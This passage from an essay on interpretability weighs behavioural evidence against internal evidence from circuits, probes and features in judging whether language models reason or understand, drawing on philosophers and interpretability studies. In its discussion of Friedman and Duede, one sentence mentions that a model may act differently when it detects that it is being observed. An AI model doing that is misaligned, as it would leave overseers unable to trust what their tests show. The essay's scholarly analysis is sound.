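One check is to replace the model's activations with the copies and measure how much worse it predicts text. But an average over many texts is weak evidence about a particular answer. For the Dallas prompt, it would be more useful to remove the error terms from that graph and see whether the replacement model still answers "Austin". If it does, the features are at least sufficient to produce the answer. The swaps that Lindsey and colleagues made in the original model are another safeguard, because the original contains everything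 that the copy leaves out.

### Why researchers cannot check every circuit

Méloux and colleagues could count the explanations that fitted their XOR network because they could search it thoroughly. Such a search is impossible even for GPT-2 Small. Each of its 144 attention heads can be in a circuit or not, which gives $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible circuits, without counting the feed-forward layers.

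A computer can sometimes search a huge number of candidates quickly by using a shortcut. For example, it can sort a list of names without trying every possible order. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the computational complexity of finding circuits, which is partly a question of whether similar shortcuts exist. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as showing that enumerating every circuit is intractable in complex models, and that the difficulty comes from the questions researchers ask as well as from their present methods.

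Complexity results usually concern the hardest cases, so they do not rule out a fast method that works well on most of the networks people train. But such a method would not guarantee that the circuit it finds is the best or the only one. Current methods often measure the effect of one component at a time. In the network that computes its output from $A$ or $B$, disabling either neuron alone changes nothing, so this approach could discard both. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

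### Evidence of several kinds

In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues proposed a framework for inner interpretability that borrows standards of evidence from cognitive neuroscience. Its main recommendations, as Méloux and colleagues summarise them, are that researchers explain a system at several levels, state hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and trust an explanation more when it has passed many different kinds of test, rather than relying on a single score.

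According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, one mistake neuroscientists learned from was inferring what a person is thinking from which part of the brain is active, even though the same part may be involved in many activities. A researcher makes a similar mistake if she concludes that a model is reasoning because a "reasoning" feature is active, when the feature may also respond to the word "wait".

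Nanda and colleagues' account of the tiny transformer that does modular addition comes close to meeting the framework's standards, because it describes both the method and the neurons that carry it out, and it passed several different tests. An accidental match might pass one, but it is hard to see how it could pass all of them.

Several tests help less if they share a weakness. For example, three interventions that use the same flexible map could all succeed because of the map. It would be more convincing to combine an intervention with a comparison to random networks and a prediction about inputs not used to develop the explanation.

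### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The last of these is probably the most useful test, since it does not require anyone to agree on the right kind of map or feature. If a researcher has found the method a model uses, she should be able to predict where that method will work and where it will fail. She has to make the prediction before she sees the results, or she can adjust the explanation to fit them.

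The circuit in GPT-2 Small gives a mixed result by this standard. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, it should fail when both names appear twice. It did make more mistakes in that case, but it still usually gave the right name the higher probability, so the circuit explains only part of the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues' account of Othello-GPT did better, because its predictions held even for boards that no legal game can reach.

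Other researchers have tried to predict more broadly when a model will succeed or fail. In 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues reported that internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language models' behaviour on kinds of input other than those used to identify the mechanisms. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and proposes a public competition with a related aim, using olympiad-level mathematics problems.

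Each case in the competition consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new names, different wording, irrelevant information or a few typing errors. Entrants predict whether the model will still succeed on the altered versions. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of them. An entry's score is the percentage of cases it labels correctly.

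The organisers planned to provide 150 problems for developing methods and to keep another 30 secret for the final test. With at least eight models, the secret problems give about 240 test cases. These cases are not independent, because every model faces the same 30 problems, and a method that misjudges a problem for one model may misjudge it for all of them.

Small changes to how a problem is written can make even strong models less accurate. In the organisers' examples, rephrasing a geometry problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and typing errors in another problem reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. The organisers chose these examples to show that such changes can mislead leading models, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

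The proposal also gives results for two simple methods, which the organisers tried on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Guessing would be right half the time. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the problem was right 58.4 per cent of the time (±7.5 points), only slightly better than guessing. A method based on signs of the model's confidence during its chain of thought was right 69.2 per cent of the time (±10.1 points). The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

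An entry could do well without identifying how the model solves a problem. Models may be less confident on problems where a small change will make them fail, so a method could succeed by detecting low confidence. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics from outside the model as well as its activations and weights. We would learn more about interpretability from the competition if an entry based on a specific mechanism beat the best entry based on confidence, especially on types of change not used in developing either one.

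## Weighing behavioural against internal evidence

A researcher who knows how a model solves a problem still has to decide how much weight to give that finding compared with the model's answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains that philosophers faced a similar choice about people in the 1970s. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who had to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, whom he called Karl, but the interpreter still had to work out from those facts what Karl believed.

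Someone who tests a language model through its public interface is roughly in the position of Davidson's interpreter, who has to work out what a speaker means from observable behaviour. A researcher who has the model's weights is closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter, who starts with all the physical facts about the speaker. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much access to the weights helps.

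### Does a claim of reasoning need internal evidence?

Grzankowski's best argument for looking inside a model is that a competent process and a crude one can produce the same answers. Anyone who claims that a model used a competent process therefore needs some evidence about the process. This is hard to dispute, but that evidence can sometimes come from behaviour. Investigators worked out how the horse Clever Hans got his answers when they found that he failed if the questioner did not know the answer.

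It is less clear what to believe before anyone has looked inside the model. Grzankowski seems to have become more willing to attribute mental states in such cases. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) recommends attributing mental states to a system that seems to have them, unless there is a special reason not to. It borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a woman has exchanged letters with a pen-pal all her life. She would not need to meet him to conclude that he had a mind, and Harnad thought it would be arbitrary for her to change her view just because he turned out to be a machine.

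On this view, internal evidence matters mainly as a possible reason to withdraw the attribution. In his earlier article, Grzankowski expected people who call a model intelligent to supply such evidence. The two positions are compatible if they concern different claims. Grzankowski and colleagues apply their default to beliefs and desires, which on some theories require fairly little, and are more cautious about consciousness and rational deliberation. So a claim that a model reasons in a demanding sense could still need more evidence than a good conversation provides.

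The default also seems weaker for a language model than for a pen-pal. Developers trained the model on text written by people with minds, so it might well sound like them even if it had no mind.

### When a mechanism counts against a mind

Critics often dismiss a model's abilities by describing how it works, for instance by saying that it only predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such a description undermines a mental explanation only if accepting one means rejecting the other and the mechanical explanation is the better one.

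Most of the familiar descriptions of what a model does, such as "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices", are compatible with mental explanations. A student's hand goes up because certain neurons fired, and also because she wants to ask a question. Similarly, a model could predict the next token after "2 + 2 =" by adding. The familiar descriptions are also not obviously better explanations. "It multiplies matrices" is true whatever the model outputs, so it doesn't help predict the output, whereas "it can keep track of other people's beliefs" predicts success on other tests of the same ability.

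Some debunking explanations may still work. For example, the many descriptions of feelings in a model's training data could fully explain why it describes having feelings, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this explanation competes with the claim that the model is conscious.

The same conditions help in judging the circuits that researchers have found. GPT-2 Small's method of discarding the repeated name competes with the claim that it understands giving, because the two lead to different answers for "Mary was thirsty, so Mary's friend John gave a drink to". The circle method in the tiny transformer does not compete with the claim that the model adds, because it is a way of adding. To debunk an ability, a tester therefore has to find both a simple mechanism and inputs on which it gives a different answer from the one the ability would give.

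### What a theory of understanding contributes

Beckmann and Queloz think that internal findings are important evidence, but only within a theory of what understanding is. One of their examples, Othello-GPT, shows why. In the version trained on random games, only the squares that made a move legal affected the model's prediction of that move, but in the version trained on championship games, distant squares with no bearing on legality also affected the prediction.

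Beckmann and Queloz think this wider pattern reflects the way strong players consider the whole board, and they regard grasping how the parts of a system depend on one another as a hallmark of understanding. But someone testing whether the model had learned the rules could count the influence of irrelevant squares as a fault, especially since the championship version predicts illegal moves more often. Both sides could accept the same measurements and still disagree about what the model should represent.

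Their other main claim is that a yes-or-no verdict on a whole model is misleading, because crude and sophisticated mechanisms work side by side. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when shortcuts may take less computation. It would be odd to say whether it understands the position without saying at which point in the game.

A critic could reply that people often need a yes or a no. An accountant deciding whether to let a model check her sums gains little from hearing that it has several mechanisms. A researcher could help her more by measuring how often each mechanism determines the answer. Suppose disabling a general circuit changes 70 answers out of 100, while disabling a set of shortcuts changes 20. The model then relies mostly on the general circuit for those problems, although backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 Small could make the figures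 misleading.

### Believing a claim or merely accepting it

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should start with behaviour. Their main example is the search for beliefs inside language models. On one proposal they discuss, an internal state is a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs, occurs across many topics and helps to produce the output. Researchers look for such states with probes trained on true and false sentences.

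However, a different state could meet much the same conditions. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A hiker may believe that the ice on a lake will probably hold, but plan her route as if it will not, because falling through would be dangerous. She accepts that the ice is unsafe without believing it. If someone across the lake needed urgent help, she might cross, although she had learned nothing new about the ice.

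Beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence but not with the context, while what a person accepts also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones might be detecting what the model believes, what it accepts for the task, or what experts commonly say. Earlier work gives some reason for caution, since one truth probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later researchers concluded that models use at least two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

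The same difficulty arises for intentions. In the rhyming experiments, a word the model does not use can still influence the line. Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, took this as a sign that the model had not committed to the chosen word the way a person commits to a plan. But people also keep a backup plan in mind and arrange their first plan so that they can switch. We cannot tell from the features alone whether the rejected rhyme reflects weak commitment or serves as a sensible fallback.

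They propose watching what a model does while varying its instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. Chalmers describes a closely related problem but does not give up on internal methods. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if a researcher knows which, that thought could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that record which of these attitudes a model has over time. He calls this thought logging, and nobody can fully do it yet.

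The gap Friedman and Duede identify is real, but it does not show that behaviour should outweigh internal evidence. Suppose a model says the ice is safe when little is at stake and unsafe when a life is at stake. Its belief may have changed, or only its advice. If a well-tested probe gave the same reading in both cases, that would suggest the belief had stayed the same and the advice had become more cautious. Testers need to vary the stakes, as Friedman and Duede recommend, but activations help when the answers are ambiguous. Behavioural evidence also has a weakness, as they acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed.

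### Feathers and electric fish

Friedman and Duede support their approach with a 2017 neuroscience article by John Krakauer and colleagues, who give the example of a scientist who studies only an ostrich feather. She would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. She would do better to notice first that birds fly by flapping their wings, and then ask how feathers help.

Their more detailed example is about weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching fish catch prey, they realised that signals across the whole body were mainly for communication, while prey produced signals over a much smaller area. When they applied signals to small areas,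 they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument for letting behaviour guide the search. But the scientists still had to study the fish's internal processing to find the filter, so the example does not show that behavioural evidence could have replaced that work. Internal evidence can also correct an expectation based on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose a rhyming word at the end of a line, but found the word already represented at the beginning. They were looking inside the model, though, because they already knew that Claude could rhyme.

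Friedman and Duede expect useful results from studying the inside of models, but they do not think this work will supply a full account, or even the largest part of one. They also think many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, can be answered without deciding whether it has beliefs.

### Can internal methods reveal thoughts at all?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further in defending behavioural evidence. They ask Claude how many ways a race between four people can finish if exactly two of them tie. Claude correctly answers 36. There are six ways to choose the pair who tie, and then six orders in which the pair and the other two can finish. Cappelen and Dever think we should assume that Claude reasoned its way to 36 unless there is evidence that it didn't, such as signs that it had memorised the answer.

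Cappelen and Dever argue that a model could be reasoning even if a sceptic looked inside for the steps and found only arithmetic on long lists of numbers. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module", named after the linguist Noam Chomsky, that stores the rules of grammar. The module is too slow for everyday use, so the speaker puts sentences together from remembered phrases and shortcuts. The module occasionally checks these sentences and corrects the shortcuts. A scientist who recorded the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is still following the rules.

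A linguist who corrected the speaker, or a community whose speech followed the rules, could do the same job as the module in her head. Something similar might be true of a model that developers train with a proof-checking program. The program applies the rules of logic, and training adjusts the model to produce proofs that pass, but a researcher who looked only at the finished model might find nothing except heuristics.

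A critic could object that this view counts too much as reasoning. If a trainer had rewarded Clever Hans for correct sums, the rules of arithmetic would have shaped his behaviour too. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the shortcuts must agree with the rules reliably, and Hans's agreed only while the questioner knew the answer. A tester then needs to know when a model's shortcuts stop agreeing with the rules, and looking inside the model can help her predict this.

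Cappelen and Dever also argue that finding a mechanism is not enough. Some researchers search for the image that activates an artificial neuron most strongly, see something like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever point out that the image is only a pattern of pixels, and that people supplied the label. If the neurons that fired when someone thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, nobody would conclude that the person was representing Argentina.

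This is a strong objection to relying on a label, but the best evidence about the Texas features is the swap with California, which does not depend on how they look. Dretske's account could then take us from showing that an internal state is useful to showing that it represents something. Cappelen and Dever allow for this. They head their discussion with the claim that mechanistic interpretability cannot help us discover a model's mental states, but in the text they claim only that its findings do not demonstrate such states "in themselves" and may do so when combined with philosophical argument. Beckmann and Queloz hold a similar view.

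### Combining three levels of evidence

van Duijn and colleagues recommend combining the kinds of evidence. They illustrate this with a false-belief story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. At the behavioural level, a tester asks where Maxi will look. At the representational level, a researcher uses a probe to find out whether the model encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is separately from where it really is. At the mechanistic level, she changes the encoded belief from blue to green and sees whether the model now sends Maxi to the green cupboard.

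Researchers have run such experiments on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Probes could decode the character's belief and the real situation separately. Changing the activations along the probes' directions affected the models' answers, including on tasks not used to train the probes. Later work found that the representations of the character's belief were sensitive to changes in the prompt that should not have mattered.

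van Duijn and colleagues also summarise how much evidence exists at each level for language models on their own:

| Ability | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| World models | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Tracking what others believe | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |
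| Consciousness | Sparse | Hardly any | Sparse |

Reasoning has no row of its own in the table, although parts of it appear under other headings. Support for world models is the most evenly balanced between behavioural and internal evidence, but the internal evidence comes mainly from narrow cases such as board games.

There is much less internal evidence about agents, meaning models that act through tools or interact with one another. The table contains no mechanistic evidence about them, and its only representational entry compares their design with a theory of consciousness. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest changing a model's representation of another player's beliefs while it plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but they know of nobody who has done this.

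Agents also make it harder to decide where to look for internal evidence. If an agent keeps a map in a file and consults it before each move, the map is not in the model's activations, but the agent could not navigate without it. A researcher who examined only the model would miss part of how the agent works. This resembles the case of a Chomsky module outside the speaker's head, except that anyone can read the file.

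Van Duijn and colleagues sensibly advise collecting several kinds of evidence. They regard a capacity as well supported when the behaviour survives changes to the test, the right information is present inside the model, and the model uses that information. This advice is less helpful when the different kinds of evidence conflict.

### Four possible results

Suppose a team gives a model controlled tests of an ability and then examines its internal workings. This table shows what each position implies for four possible results. The verdicts are extrapolated from the general arguments, because most of these philosophers and researchers have not discussed all four cases.

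| Position | Passes, general algorithm found | Passes, only heuristics found | Fails, mechanism present | Passes, nothing readable found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grzankowski in 2024 | Competent at this task | Probably not competent | Has a competent process that does not control the answer | Undecided |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Has grasped a principle, if the algorithm connects facts | Relies on cruder mechanisms here, perhaps not elsewhere | Has some understanding that other mechanisms override | No verdict |
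| Friedman and Duede | Promising, if it works in other settings | Needs tests where the heuristics might fail | Unreliable in practice | Needs tests in more settings |
| Cappelen and Dever | Reasons, as the answers already suggested | May still be following the rules | Mistakes do not show that it lacks the ability | Reasons, unless there is evidence against it |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | The algorithm does not debunk the ability | Depends on whether the heuristics explain its success better | May have an ability that it fails to show | Default stands for undemanding states |
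| van Duijn and colleagues | Strong support | Weak support for a general ability | The ability may be disconnected from the answer | Indirect support |

The tiny transformer is the clearest example of a model with a general algorithm. Once it can add numbers it has not seen together, almost everyone can agree that it has a general method for its task. Searle would still deny that running the method amounts to thinking. Friedman and Duede would have little to test, because the model can only add.

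**Only heuristics.** Claude's method for 36 + 59 shows why this result is hard to interpret. Claude combines a rough estimate of the sum with the correct last digit. If $s$ is the true sum and $e$ the estimate, this method is right whenever

$$|e - s| < 5$$

because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. If Claude's estimates are always within five, the two heuristics together form a perfectly good method. But for two 20-digit numbers, estimating the sum to within five is nearly as hard as adding them, so the method should break down unless the model has another way to add.

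This makes the positions testable. If the model starts making mistakes at the length where its estimates become too rough, the heuristics explain its success better than a general ability to add. If it keeps getting the sums right, the researchers have probably missed part of the mechanism. Errors would be much harder to find in Cappelen and Dever's imagined speaker, whose shortcuts match the rules almost perfectly. In such a case, the disagreement would be mostly about what to call reasoning.

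Before it could add new pairs, the tiny transformer also went through a stage in which its general circuit did not control its answers. Beckmann and Queloz explain that researchers disabled everything except this circuit to see how well it worked alone. This test matters because finding something that resembles the right mechanism does not show that it could produce the right answers.

Nobody has isolated a complete mechanism for most failures of large models, but some failures suggest that the model has the ability it appears to lack. Models that learn "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", but according to van Duijn and colleagues, they can easily reverse facts given in the prompt. Other failures come from the way the input is split up. A model may receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", which makes it difficult to count the letter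 r. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than thought.

In one riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy, saying "He is my son." Models have given the familiar answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even in a version where his mother has just died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although they know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals. Such mistakes show that familiar wording can override what a person or model knows.

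Whether a hidden mechanism matters depends on the claim. It would support the claim that training can produce the ability, but it would not help a patient whose doctor relied on the model's answers.

**Nothing readable.** This is probably the commonest result with current methods, given that Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of their prompts. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how good the search was. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model uses a general algorithm. Her method finds such an algorithm with probability $q$ if there is one, and never finds one that is not there. After an unsuccessful search, the probability should be

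$$\frac{0.5(1-q)}{0.5(1-q)+0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The probability falls only to 43 per cent if $q$ is 0.25, but to 9 per cent if $q$ is 0.9. An unsuccessful search with a weak method should therefore leave her view almost unchanged, and strong behavioural evidence could easily outweigh it. Researchers could estimate $q$ by trying their method on models whose algorithms they already know.

### Could internal evidence show that a model is general?

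These results all concern one ability, whereas Bubeck and his colleagues made a claim about general intelligence. A circuit for addition explains only how a model adds, and a model could add very well while being hopeless at everything else. Studying one task after another would take far too long, and no finite list of circuits would cover tasks that nobody has thought of.

A better candidate is a mechanism that a model reuses in many tasks. People's scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, but researchers can't assume that a model's scores do the same. If they showed that solving equations, planning a journey and following a legal argument all depended on the same mechanism, success at one would be better evidence that the model could do the others.

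Some attention heads, which Beckmann and Queloz call induction heads, respond to a repeated token by copying whatever followed it earlier. They work on both names and random sequences. They probably also help large models learn from examples in a prompt, though the evidence for this is mainly behavioural.

Friedman and Duede describe another candidate, the function vector. Researchers give a model several examples of a task, find the attention heads that contribute most, and add together their average outputs. The vector seems to represent the task and can make the model perform it. Each vector is specific to one task, so the general part would be whatever lets the model form and use such vectors.

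The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude is the most relevant example, because different tasks could use the same intermediate result. But removing much of the workspace's contents hardly affected Claude's answers to knowledge questions, so Claude does a lot without it.

To test for sharing, researchers can compare the circuits for different tasks. The circuit that completes names in GPT-2 Small uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. If a second task also used 26 heads, chosen at random, the expected overlap would be

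$$\frac{26 \times 26}{144} \approx 4.7$$

Five shared heads would therefore be unremarkable, while 15 would need an explanation. The researchers would then have to disable the shared heads and check that performance on both tasks fell more than it did after disabling other heads of similar importance.

Even a large overlap between the parts a model uses for different tasks might not be evidence of general intelligence. Every answer depends on the final matrix that turns activations into token scores, so disabling it would ruin every task, but that doesn't make it the source of general intelligence. Other shared parts might only recognise the format of a question. To support a claim about intelligence, a shared mechanism would have to do something that varied problems require, such as keeping an intermediate result available or applying a newly learned rule. Deciding which functions count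 again requires a theory of intelligence.

A model without shared mechanisms could still be general, because it might have thousands of separate ones that together covered as many tasks as a person can do. Hendrycks and Mollick both define general intelligence by what a system can do, so such a model could meet their definitions. But its success would give less reason to expect it to handle a new kind of problem, because its existing mechanisms might not apply. Researchers could use a shared mechanism to predict which unfamiliar problems a model would solve, but they would still have to test it on a wide range of those problems to check their predictions.
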